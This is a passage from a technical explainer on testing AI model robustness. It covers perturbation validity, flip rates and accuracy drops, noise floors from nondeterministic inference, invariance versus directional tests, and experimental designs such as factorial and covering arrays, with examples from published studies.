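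The remaining type consists of two separate sets, one from normal conditions and one from abnormal ones. The sets can differ in size and source, so a tester could compare 5,000 photographs from clear days with 800 from foggy days. This type suits comparisons of overall performance and real conditions that are hard to stage. The main difference between the sets has to be the factor under test, which is often hard to ensure. If the foggy photographs were taken in November, when people wear darker coats and fewer of them are outdoors, part of a drop in performance might come from these differences instead of the fog. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing clear-day photographs with similar clothing, lighting and numbers of people.

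### Keeping the correct answer known

Adding fog to a photograph of a pedestrian does not change the correct answer, because the pedestrian is still there. It is harder to predict whether a change to text will alter the correct answer. If it does and the tester does not notice, a model that responds correctly appears to fail, and one that keeps its original answer appears robust.

The tester has to know the correct answer for the changed input, but it can differ from the answer for the original. ISO's draft gives the example of adding a positive phrase to a text, which should not make a sentiment detector much less confident that the text is positive. Checking whether outputs to related inputs have the expected relation is called metamorphic testing.

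AESIA's test for the system that detects false reports replaces 5% of the words with random ones from a general Spanish vocabulary, which can easily change the correct answer. In a 200-word complaint, that means ten replacements. If 20 of the words carry essential facts, such as "not", "stole" or a date, there is a 66% chance that at least one will change. A random word may also make a true account incoherent, which could be a legitimate reason to doubt it. The provider would then mistake a reasonable response for excessive sensitivity. Replacing words only with synonyms that suit the sentence would be safer, but the provider would still need to check the results.

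### Checking by rule, by people and by a second model

A rule can sometimes guarantee that a change to the input leaves the correct answer the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changed only the names or the number formats in school mathematics problems, for example writing "60 percent" for "60%", and discarded ambiguous cases. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) changes computer code only where it can establish that the change is safe. For example, swapping the two sides of a plus sign is safe for numbers but not for text, because the plus sign joins text in the order given. If the type is unclear, the tool leaves the code unchanged. The test therefore covers less of the ambiguous code, where a model might have the most trouble.

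The rules used to vary an input also need checking. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) manually examined 39 published code transformations that were supposed to preserve a program's meaning and found that 23 changed it. A simple script can confirm that an edit changed only what the tester intended. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), which studies software that translates written proofs into code, used a character-by-character comparison to confirm this for all 2,637 local edits. For rewordings of whole proofs, such a comparison can confirm only that the numbers and symbols were kept, so the researchers also read a sample of 100 pairs and found that the meaning was unchanged in all of them.

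Human review is the usual way to check whether a change alters meaning, but the answers depend heavily on what reviewers are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking whether two sentences are similar, because people tend to say yes when the sentences share many words, even if the meanings differ. It instead asked reviewers whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Reviewers should also not know how the model responded. In *EST-PRM* (2026), three experts checked 500 altered mathematical arguments without seeing the type of change or the model's scores. They found that 3.6% of the arguments with one type of change were invalid, and the researchers removed invalid arguments from the analysis.

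That is a low rate. Liu and colleagues had members of their team compare altered questions and instructions with the originals. The meaning and key information survived in 88% of the texts with the fewest typing errors, 77% at the middle level and 63% at the highest. For rewrites that imitated the English of second-language speakers, the figures ranged from 60% to 73%, depending on the first language imitated. These percentages are imprecise because the samples came from only 45 original texts. Even so, a drop in performance on these texts clearly can't be attributed entirely to a lack of robustness.

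Altering an image can also change what it shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to classify images from five automatic test generators. On average, only 38% of the recognisable house-number digits still showed the original digit. With one generator, people recognised 90% of the images as digits, but only 9% of those as the original digit. Checking that an altered image looks valid is therefore not enough. However, these generators search for images that a classifier labels differently from the original, and turning a 5 into a convincing 1 is an easy way to produce one. Random camera noise would probably change the digit much less often.

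Other models can check far more altered examples than people can. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) used one model to estimate whether the original and altered texts implied each other, and another to detect unnatural wording. In one test on film reviews, deleting an influential word changed a small language model's classification in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% counted as failures after filtering with these checks.

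Most of the apparent failures may have been invalid, but the filter also made many mistakes. Annotators judged that 82% of 297 altered texts had kept their label. The share was 94.7% among texts that passed the filter's check on meaning, but 66 of the 108 texts it rejected had also kept their label, so some of the fall from 17.57% to 1.71% probably came from discarding valid tests. The filter could also be too lenient. One of the study's examples changes praise for a "fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and still scores well enough to pass.

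The checking model should at least differ from the model under test, since both might otherwise misunderstand a text in the same way. *perturber* (2026), a service that alters texts for testing, used a separate language model to compare the two versions of twelve science questions for which the tested model had changed its answer. The separate model rated all twelve pairs equivalent, including one in which "Which" had become "hWahc". Most people could probably still read that question, so the rating seems reasonable.

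Whatever the method, people should inspect the apparent failures, because invalid changes to the input are likely to be more common among them than in the test as a whole. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 967 apparent failures by hand and found that 62% were real. Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. One such change turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Repeating the test did not remove these cases. When the researchers ran each failing test ten times, 46% of the failures caused by faulty inputs recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real ones, so a failure that recurs reliably may be a sign of a bad test.

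### Factors nobody thought of

The checklist for computer vision later grew to over 1,000 entries, according to *test data for dependable computer vision applications*, but nobody can know how many, if any, are still missing.

Two teams can roughly estimate how many factors they have both missed by making their lists separately. Suppose one team finds 40 factors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's factors, so if it also found half of all factors, there are about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

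Engineers can also record conditions that might stand in for an unknown cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture suggests time and location. If the detector performs worse in one city after the engineers have accounted for fog, dirt and every other listed factor, something about that city is missing from the table, perhaps the colour of the street lighting or the design of the crossings. This only works for places and seasons in the data, so some factors will remain unknown until the system fails in use.

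## Choosing what to measure

Once the tester has a list of factors and data in which they vary, the tester can compare the model's overall performance before and after a perturbation, or count how many individual outputs change. The two results can look contradictory.

### A one-point drop and 110 changed results

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, first as written and then with typing errors added. It gets 900 right the first time and 890 the second.

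| | Right with typing errors | Wrong with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right as written | 840 | 60 |
| Wrong as written | 50 | 50 |

The performance drop is only 1 percentage point, but of the 1,000 answers, 60 went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changed, is therefore at least 11%. It could be as high as 16%, because the model may have given two different wrong answers to the 50 questions it got wrong both times.

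McNemar's test checks whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. It ignores the questions with the same result both times and uses only the *b* = 60 that became wrong and the *c* = 50 that became right:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 10² / 110 ≈ 0.91

If typing errors were equally likely to help and to hurt, about 34% of such tests would still give a value of 0.91 or more. The test detects no drop, because 0.91 is below the usual threshold of 3.84, which chance alone exceeds 5% of the time.

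Both findings are true because the drop depends on the difference between 60 and 50, and the flip rate depends on their sum. If the typing errors had made ten right answers wrong and changed nothing else, the drop would also be 1 point. But that drop would be detectable, because ten changes would all go the same way by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Accuracy may have dropped even if the test can't detect it. The 95% confidence interval here runs from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 3.1, so a supplier required to keep the loss within 2 points could not claim to have done so. Whether overall accuracy or changes to individual answers matter more depends on the use. If a company only needs a certain number of correct answers per day, it loses little when some answers get worse and others improve. But when a typing error changes a patient's advice from "go to hospital" to "stay at home",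 a better answer for another patient doesn't make up for it.

If the two runs had used different questions, the interval would be ±2.7 points instead of ±2.1. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison because it removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Pairing works only if both figures cover exactly the same items. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, kept only the rewritten cases on which the physicians' majority verdict had not changed. The physicians seemed to do better on these than on the full set of original cases, but the gain disappeared when the researchers recalculated the baseline on only the cases they had kept.

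### Eight measures and what they require

In the table, *yᵢⱼ* is the model's output on item *i* in variant *j*, and *sᵢⱼ* is its score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). *Aⱼ* is the average score in variant *j*, and variant 0 is the unchanged input. *n* is the number of items and *m* is the number of variants.

| Measure | Formula | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | *A*₀ − *A*₁ | Correct answers |
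| Flip rate | Share of items with *yᵢ*₁ ≠ *yᵢ*₀ | Paired outputs |
| Failure rate on a specified test | Share of items whose outputs break a stated rule | Paired outputs, unless the rule mentions the correct answer |
| Spread between best and worst variant | maxⱼ *Aⱼ* − minⱼ *Aⱼ* | Correct answers |
| Worst case per item | (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ *sᵢⱼ* | Correct answers |
| Output variance | (1/*nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*yᵢⱼ* − *ȳᵢ*)² | Outputs for several variants |
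| Local derivative | [*f*(*u* + *h*) − *f*(*u*)] / *h* | Paired outputs |
| Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratio (larger is better) | −10 log₁₀[(1/*m*) Σⱼ 1/*Aⱼ*²] | Correct answers, if *A* is accuracy |

The performance drop suits a requirement about averages, and performance can be measured by something other than accuracy. AESIA also lists the largest single error, which matters more than the average error for an insulin pump. A tester should always report performance without the perturbation too. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives a version of the drop that divides accuracy with the perturbation by accuracy without it, so 1 means no loss. A detector that falls from 60% to 58% then scores higher (0.97) than one that falls from 95% to 90% (0.95), although the second is the better choice because it is more accurate both with and without the perturbation.

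The flip rate suits large collections of unlabelled recordings, but it doesn't show whether the new output is better or worse. It also needs a definition of "the same output", since two good summaries of a document rarely match word for word. A specified test defines this with a rule, such as that each box around a pedestrian must stay within ten pixels of its position in the clear image. ISO's draft on neural networks allows the resulting failure rate as an alternative to the performance drop.

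The spread is useful when several variants are equally legitimate and none is the obvious "normal" one, as with the wording of a question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside the largest drop from the original wording, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Typing errors and similar changes to words lowered the scores of two commercial models from 2025 by up to 6.5 points (Claude Opus 4.5) and 9.3 points (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning). When another model paraphrased the questions, Llama 3.1 8B's largest drop was 0.00, but its best and worst scores were 3.23 points apart because the paraphrases had made some questions easier.

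The spread tends to grow with the number of variants. If ten variants are equally difficult but random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the spread will average about 3 points. A tester should therefore report the number of variants and compare spreads only between tests that used the same number.

Worst-case scoring counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every variant. Suppose a model scores 90% in each of ten variants. If it always fails on the same questions, its worst-case score is also 90%, but if its failures are independent, the score is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This measure suits applications where each person should get a correct answer however they phrase the question. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues that tested language models this way. Even strong models did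 much worse on their worst wordings, which were often unpredictable, so a developer can't simply tell users which phrasings to avoid.

Output variance suits numerical outputs, such as a temperature forecast, and Sobol' indices divide this variance among factors. For right-or-wrong results, the variance for each item is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of variants in which the model gets the item right. This is largest when *p* is one half.

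The local derivative is useful for continuous outputs, such as a confidence score, but not for labels, which stay constant until they suddenly change. The step *h* must be small enough to stay near the chosen point but large enough for its effect to exceed random variation in the output. Multiplying the derivative by the factor's standard deviation in use makes effects comparable across units, such as millimetres of rain and degrees of temperature.

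Taguchi's ratio combines the level of performance and its consistency in one number, in decibels. The pedestrian detector's rates of 95%, 93%, 90% and 70% give −1.41 dB. A detector that found 87% in every condition, the same average, would do better at −1.21 dB. But one that found 85% everywhere would also score −1.41 dB, so the ratio alone doesn't reveal whether a detector is consistently mediocre or good with one serious weakness. (For outputs with a target value, Taguchi used 10 log₁₀(*ȳ*²/*s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation, which needs no correct answers.)

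Some other scores make sense only in comparison with other models. Separability scores estimate the smallest perturbation that would change a network's decision. Curvature scores measure how simple the shape formed by the network's outputs is, on the theory that inputs disturb a simpler shape less. ISO's draft says to use the methods it cites for both scores only to compare models, not to assess robustness in absolute terms. Effective robustness, which Ben Braiek and Khomh also describe, is a model's accuracy in changed conditions minus the accuracy that other models with the same normal performance usually achieve in those conditions. If models that find 90% of pedestrians in clear weather typically find 75% in fog, one of them that finds 80% in fog has an effective robustness of 5 points. Mean corruption error, common in image testing, also depends on a reference network. These scores can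 help a manufacturer choose between two networks, but the manufacturer still needs a drop in performance or a failure rate to compare with its limit.

### Measuring the noise floor

Some of the 110 changed results might have occurred without any typing errors, because many models give different outputs for the same input. To measure this noise floor, the tester runs the unchanged questions twice and counts the results that differ. Doing the same with the perturbed questions also helps.

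Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model answers question *i* correctly as written, and *qᵢ* the probability with typing errors. Two independent runs of the original then differ with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and a run of the original differs from a run of the perturbed version with probability *pᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*) + *qᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Write *N*₀ for the share of results that differ between two runs of the originals, *N*₁ for the share between two runs of the perturbed questions, and *C* for the share between originals and perturbed questions. On average,

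*C* − (*N*₀ + *N*₁)/2 = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²

The tester can measure everything on the left, and the right side is zero if the perturbation has no effect. In the example, *C* is 11%. If *N*₀ is 8% and *N*₁ is 9%, subtracting their average from *C* leaves 2.5 points. The square root of 0.025 is about 0.16, so the typing errors typically changed a question's chance of a correct answer by about 16 percentage points. If both noise floors are zero, the typing errors caused all 110 changes.

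All three shares must come from the same kind of comparison. If a model gives its less common result 10% of the time, two runs differ 18% of the time, but a set of ten runs includes at least one difference 65% of the time. Comparing a noise floor measured over ten runs with a single perturbed run would therefore hide real effects.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a mismatch occurs. The researchers tested three language models on 150 tasks that involved calling software functions, running each task ten times at a temperature of 0. Results differed between runs on only one task for one model, three for another and four for the third. They then varied the requests in four harmless ways, such as adding a general instruction to use the tools provided. Accuracy hardly moved, and Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 82% throughout, but the set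 of tasks that each model passed changed.

The paper reports that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. However, it measures variation from rewording on single tasks and variation from rerunning on the total score, where changes to individual tasks average out. When both are measured on single tasks, using the rerun figures in the paper's appendix, the ratio falls to about 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1 for Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that rewording a request to that last model mattered no more than sending it again.

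Romanou and colleagues ran each version of their questions only once. As they acknowledge, their measure of variation between wordings therefore includes any run-to-run noise and gives only an upper limit on the effect of wording. Scoring errors can also add false changes.

The value of repeating runs depends on what the tester is estimating. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), about 80% of coding problems gave the same result in all five runs, averaged over 16 models. For a typical model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around the score by only about 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. But a robustness test compares two scores on the same problems, which removes much of that uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that reducing run-to-run noise could make small differences considerably easier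 to detect in paired comparisons of models on a set of mathematics problems. Because a robustness test is also a paired comparison, repetition would probably narrow its confidence interval by more than 14%.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At a temperature above 0 it chooses partly at random. At 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, so identical inputs should give identical outputs, but often they don't.

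The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Rounding can make a model's answer depend on server traffic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and its software uses an order of additions that is fast for a batch of that size. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens have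 almost equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Users thus cannot control other people's traffic, but the operator can remove its effect by accepting slower processing. When Thinking Machines used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some widely used programs for running language models have begun to adopt the method.

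Hardware can also affect a model's score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Reasoning models varied more than the others because an early difference can grow more over a long chain of reasoning.

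Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated the effect of batching from other causes by running each input alone, then alone again, then in a batch. Repeating an input alone changed nothing. In one small model, moving from single inputs to batches of 32 changed the chosen token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. At that rate, if the changes are independent, a 300-token answer has about a 43% chance of containing at least one.

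The same researchers found that this noise can disappear at some input lengths. For one model, batching altered the scores at about 54% of steps with 256-token inputs, but at none with 512-token inputs. A tester who measured the noise floor only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that there was no noise. The repeated runs should therefore use the same hardware, number format, input lengths and load as the perturbation test. Mixing original and perturbed inputs in random order also prevents a busy hour on the server from affecting only one set.

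### When the output should change

Most of these measures favour a model whose output stays the same, but the output should change when the correct answer does. ISO's draft takes examples of tests for both from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to a social media post. In a directional test, the change should move the output a particular way, as when the tester adds a positive phrase to text given to a sentiment detector. Each test produces a failure rate.

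The draft's directional rule for the sentiment detector allows a small fall in confidence, so a broken model that gives every text a confidence of 50% would satisfy it and pass every invariance test too. To detect such a model, the tester has to require confidence to rise.

Researchers call a failure to respond to a relevant change "excessive invariance". Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image classifiers can have this problem while also being too sensitive to irrelevant changes. They could replace the main content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activity. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) then found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against excessive sensitivity made excessive invariance worse. If a classifier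 learns to ignore every change up to a certain size, and a change of that size can turn a 3 into an 8, it must get one of the two digits wrong. Both papers used images deliberately altered to exploit the weakness, so they don't show how often it matters in ordinary use.

More recent work shows that the same fault occurs when the questions are simple and the changes are clearly visible. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, each pair showing the same subject with a usual and an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and then with four. They asked 16 models that accept images and text to count the part. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the usual images to 49.5% on the unusual ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the unusual images, the models gave the usual number.

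Removing a part caused more of these errors than adding one. Warning the models that some images might be altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. The main test ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four of the models added just 3.8 points. A low flip rate on these pairs would be a sign of failure, so the useful measure is the share of pairs in which the correct answer changed and the output did not.

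A test set in which one answer is nearly always correct can hide a model's failures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), every model correctly answered yes when asked whether a normal four-legged animal had four legs, but a program that always answered yes would also have scored 100%. On images with an extra leg, where the correct answer was no, average accuracy was 25%. *FormInv* (2026), which tests whether models judge a theorem the same way when its wording changes, guards against this by including equal numbers of true and false statements.

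*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) argues that a reliable model should keep its answer when only the wording of a question changes, but refuse or flag the question if a change makes it unanswerable. For example, if a nurse asks for a dose that depends on body weight and the record doesn't include the patient's weight, the model should ask for the weight.

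## Designing the test runs

After choosing the measure, the tester must decide which combinations of conditions to test. A run tests the model on the whole test set under one combination, such as 5,000 photographs with dense fog and a clean lens.

### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest plan is to test under normal conditions, change one factor, return it to normal, and then change the next. It is also popular: Venton and Wright cite a survey in which 34% of papers did this. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses these shares of pedestrians:

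| | Sharp image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 4% | 5% |
| Low light | 6% | 17% |

An engineer who changes one factor at a time tests only three of these four cells. As with fog and dirt earlier, adding the separate effects underestimates the error rate for blur and low light together, predicting 7% when the true rate is 17%. Testing more photographs in the same three cells would not correct the prediction. Blur adds 1 percentage point to the error rate in normal light and 11 in low light, so even its measured effect depends on the starting condition.

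With more factors, the plan leaves out far more. Saltelli and Annoni showed this with a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Scale every factor so that its range has length 1. The possible conditions then fill a square for two factors, a cube for three, and a ten-dimensional cube for ten. If normal conditions lie at the centre, changing one factor moves the test at most ½ away from it. Every tested point therefore lies in the ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces of the cube. In three dimensions this ball fills 52% of the cube, but in ten it fills only

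(π⁵/5!) × (½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025

or about 0.25%. The other 99.75% includes all 1,024 corners, where every factor is at an extreme.

That percentage measures how much of the space the tests leave out, not how wrong the conclusions are. If the effects add up, changing one factor at a time gives the right answer even in the corners. No practical number of runs can fill a ten-dimensional cube either. The main weakness is that the tests never combine factors, so they can't show whether the effects add up.

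Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why people keep varying one factor at a time. Models crash more often when several factors change together, and a proper analysis may reveal more uncertainty than a client wants to see. Varying one factor also makes the results easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from that factor.

### Full and fractional factorial designs

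A full factorial design tests every combination, so it reveals every interaction. Two on/off factors need four runs, but ten need 1,024. At ten minutes per run, that takes a week. With three levels per factor instead of two, ten factors need 59,049 runs.

A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen part of the full set. Suppose the engineer adds image compression to the factors in the table, and compression actually has no effect. A full design needs eight runs. A half fraction might use these four:

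| Run | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Compression only | 4% |
| Low light only | 6% |
| Blur only | 5% |
| All three | 17% |

The error rate averages 10.5% with compression and 5.5% without it, but the 5-point difference comes entirely from the interaction between low light and blur. This design can't distinguish that interaction from the effect of compression, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Running the other four combinations would separate the two.

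Running a larger fraction of the possible combinations avoids the most likely confusions between effects. For ten on/off factors, a standard 128-run fraction separates all the individual effects and all the interactions between pairs, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. A 16-run fraction can estimate the individual effects only if interactions between pairs are negligible too.

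In an orthogonal array, every combination of two factors' settings occurs equally often. The L12 array, which MIT OpenCourseWare prints in full, tests 11 two-level factors in 12 runs. To estimate a factor's effect, the engineer compares the average of the six runs at one level with the average of the six at the other. Interactions still distort these averages, but the L12 spreads the distortion over many factors. The interaction in the example would shift the estimate for each of the nine other factors by about 1.7 points up or down, instead of shifting one of them by 5. If many pairs of factors interact, these shifts can add up.

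### Covering arrays

A covering array includes every combination of settings of any two factors, or any three, at least once. Unlike an orthogonal array, it doesn't require the combinations to occur equally often, so it never needs more runs (NIST, 2019).

Six runs are enough to test every pair of ten on/off factors in all four combinations of settings. In the first run, all the factors are off. The tester then switches each factor on in three of the other five runs, using a different set of three for each factor. There are exactly ten such sets. Any two factors are both off in the first run. They are both on at least once, because two sets of three runs out of five must overlap, and each is on without the other at least once, because the sets differ. The number of runs grows slowly with the number of factors, and the same method covers every pair for 126 factors in ten runs.

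Covering every triple takes a few more runs. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows an array that covers every triple of ten on/off factors in 13 runs. The L12 array happens to cover them in 12.

Programs such as ACTS and PICT generate these arrays and can exclude impossible combinations. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 34 combinations are valid, but nine runs cover every valid pair.

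Covering arrays are better for finding failures than for measuring effects. Lanus and Freeman (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that if a run fails, the array may not show which combination caused the failure. Small arrays also change many factors at once. In the six-run array, the last five runs have an average of six factors switched on, and nobody may be able to see the pedestrian in a photograph with fog, dirt, blur, darkness, noise and compression. A tester can avoid this by running the normal condition, each factor alone and each pair alone. For ten factors that takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs, but each result is easy to interpret.

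### Space-filling designs and Morris screening

On/off settings suit dirt on a lens better than visibility, which can take any value from 50 m to 1 km. For continuous factors, Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs over the whole range. With 100 runs, the tester divides each factor's distribution into 100 equally likely slices, takes one value from each, and shuffles each factor's values separately. Each run then uses one value of every factor. Every factor takes 100 different values, whereas a grid of 100 runs for two factors would use only ten values of each. The shuffling treats the factors as independent, so correlated factors need a modified version of the method.

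Random shuffling can still leave gaps between the tested combinations. Quasi-random sampling, for example with a Sobol' sequence, uses a fixed rule to spread them evenly, and the tester can extend the sequence if the first runs are not enough.

The tester can use the results to fit an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the outcome of further runs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) suggests that one common type of emulator works well with 10 to 100 runs per factor. For a formula that predicts the stress in a material from ten inputs, an emulator based on 1,000 runs ranked the inputs as accurately as two million direct runs. An AI model's average accuracy over thousands of images may vary smoothly enough for an emulator to predict, but its label for a single image can change abruptly.

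Morris screening identifies the factors that matter. The tester starts at a random combination of settings, changes one factor, leaves it changed, and then changes the next, until every factor has changed once. With ten factors, one path takes 11 runs, so ten paths from different starting points take 110. Each step changes only one factor, so the results are easy to interpret, but the settings of the other factors differ from path to path.

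In the example, low light would add 2 points on some paths and 12 on others. The large average shows that low light matters, and the variation shows that its effect is nonlinear or depends on another factor. The method doesn't identify the other factor, so the tester needs more runs to find that it is blur.

For ten factors, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Runs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
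| One factor at a time | 11 | Individual effects near normal conditions |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | All effects and interactions |
| Fractional factorial | 128 | Individual effects and interactions between pairs |
| L12 orthogonal array | 12 | Individual effects, if interactions are small |
| Covering array for pairs | 6 | Failures that one or two factors cause |
| Covering array for triples | 12 | Failures that up to three factors cause |
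| Latin hypercube or quasi-random, with an emulator | 100–1,000 | Effects across continuous ranges |
| Morris screening, ten paths | 110 | Which factors matter and which have uneven effects |

The figures for the factorial designs and arrays assume two levels per factor.

### Combinatorial testing of AI models

Combinatorial testing uses covering arrays, or measures how many combinations an existing set of tests includes. According to NIST's project page *Autonomous Systems*, research has found that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors. The page gives the example of a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode encountered a white truck against a bright sky. The other two factors were the truck's height and its angle to the car.

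This limit may not apply to neural networks. In ordinary software, a few conditions may combine to make the program run faulty code. A neural network's errors may instead accumulate as an image gets worse in many small ways.

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested combined image changes on three networks that steer a car. They started with 19 road images and seven kinds of change, including blur, brightness and rotation, at ten strengths each. For each image, they kept only the changes that, applied alone, moved every network's steering angle by at most 2.5 degrees. They generated between 33 and 126 tests per image to cover all pairs of the remaining settings.

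Many changes that had passed alone failed in combination. For one image, 95 of 121 tests moved the steering angle of a network called Chauffeur by more than 2.5 degrees, and 29 moved that of another network, Autumn, by that much. A third network, Rambo, passed every test on eight of the 19 images.

These failures don't prove that the changes interacted. Seven changes that each shift the steering by 2.5 degrees in the same direction add up to 17.5 degrees without interacting. Rotating a road image may also change the correct steering angle. The study did not compare its arrays with an equal number of random combinations, and *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021) also left that comparison to future work. A 2023 study of automated driving by Klück and colleagues, which NIST quotes, provides some evidence on how the two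 compare. Tests that covered every triple found all the types of fault in the study, while random testing did not find them all in every experiment.

Teams can also measure coverage in data they already have. Lanus and Freeman illustrate this with four animals and three yes/no features. The features form three pairs, each with four possible combinations, for a total of 12. The four animals include ten of these, so the coverage is 83%. In research they describe, a network trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California did worse on Northern California, but one trained on the north did not get worse in the south. The northern images included more of the south's pairs of conditions than the southern images did of the north's. This fits the idea that missing combinations cause failures, although two regions are too few to establish it.

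*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses tests of single perturbations and pairs to predict the results for triples. With three perturbations at six severity levels each, including zero, there are 216 combinations. The system runs the 91 in which at most two perturbations are present and trains a statistical model on the results to predict the other 125. On four image tasks and one language task, the paper reports an aggregate error below 7%, with 60–80% less computation. But when all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, the error reached 10.9 percentage points. A tester who cares most about severe combinations should therefore run some of them. Doing so also improved the predictions in the study.

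### Crossed designs

To compare several versions of a model, engineers use a crossed design, which tests every controlled setting under the same set of uncontrolled conditions. Testing four versions of the detector under the 12 conditions of an L12 array takes 48 runs. No version can look better just because its photographs had less fog. Engineers can also use the design to find interactions between controlled and uncontrolled factors, such as the one Ina Tile exploited.

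Some settings can be tested in every input condition with almost no extra computation. To compare ten confidence thresholds, the engineers can run the network once in each condition, save its scores, and apply all ten thresholds to them. Comparing ten sets of training data, however, requires training the network ten times.

If runs are expensive, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture suggests combining the uncontrolled factors into two conditions, one with all the settings that raise the output and one with all those that lower it. Testing four versions under both conditions takes only eight runs. Engineers must already know the direction of each factor's effect, and they can't tell which factor caused a difference.

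In *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*, Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that sort pairs of genes into three classes. They crossed three controlled factors: the share of each class in the training data, the algorithm and the dataset. The class shares must add up to 100%, so one can't change alone. The researchers used seven mixtures: three with one class at 98%, three with two classes at 49.5% each, and one with equal shares. They tested each mixture with two algorithms, a neural network and XGBoost (a method based on decision trees), on two datasets, which gave 28 combinations.

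They tested each combination on data with equal class shares, with the same shares as in training, and with those shares roughly reversed. With three repetitions, this came to 84 experiments for each kind of test data, each taking about half an hour. Test conditions were the same for every training mixture only when the test data had equal shares, so that part comes closest to a true crossed design.

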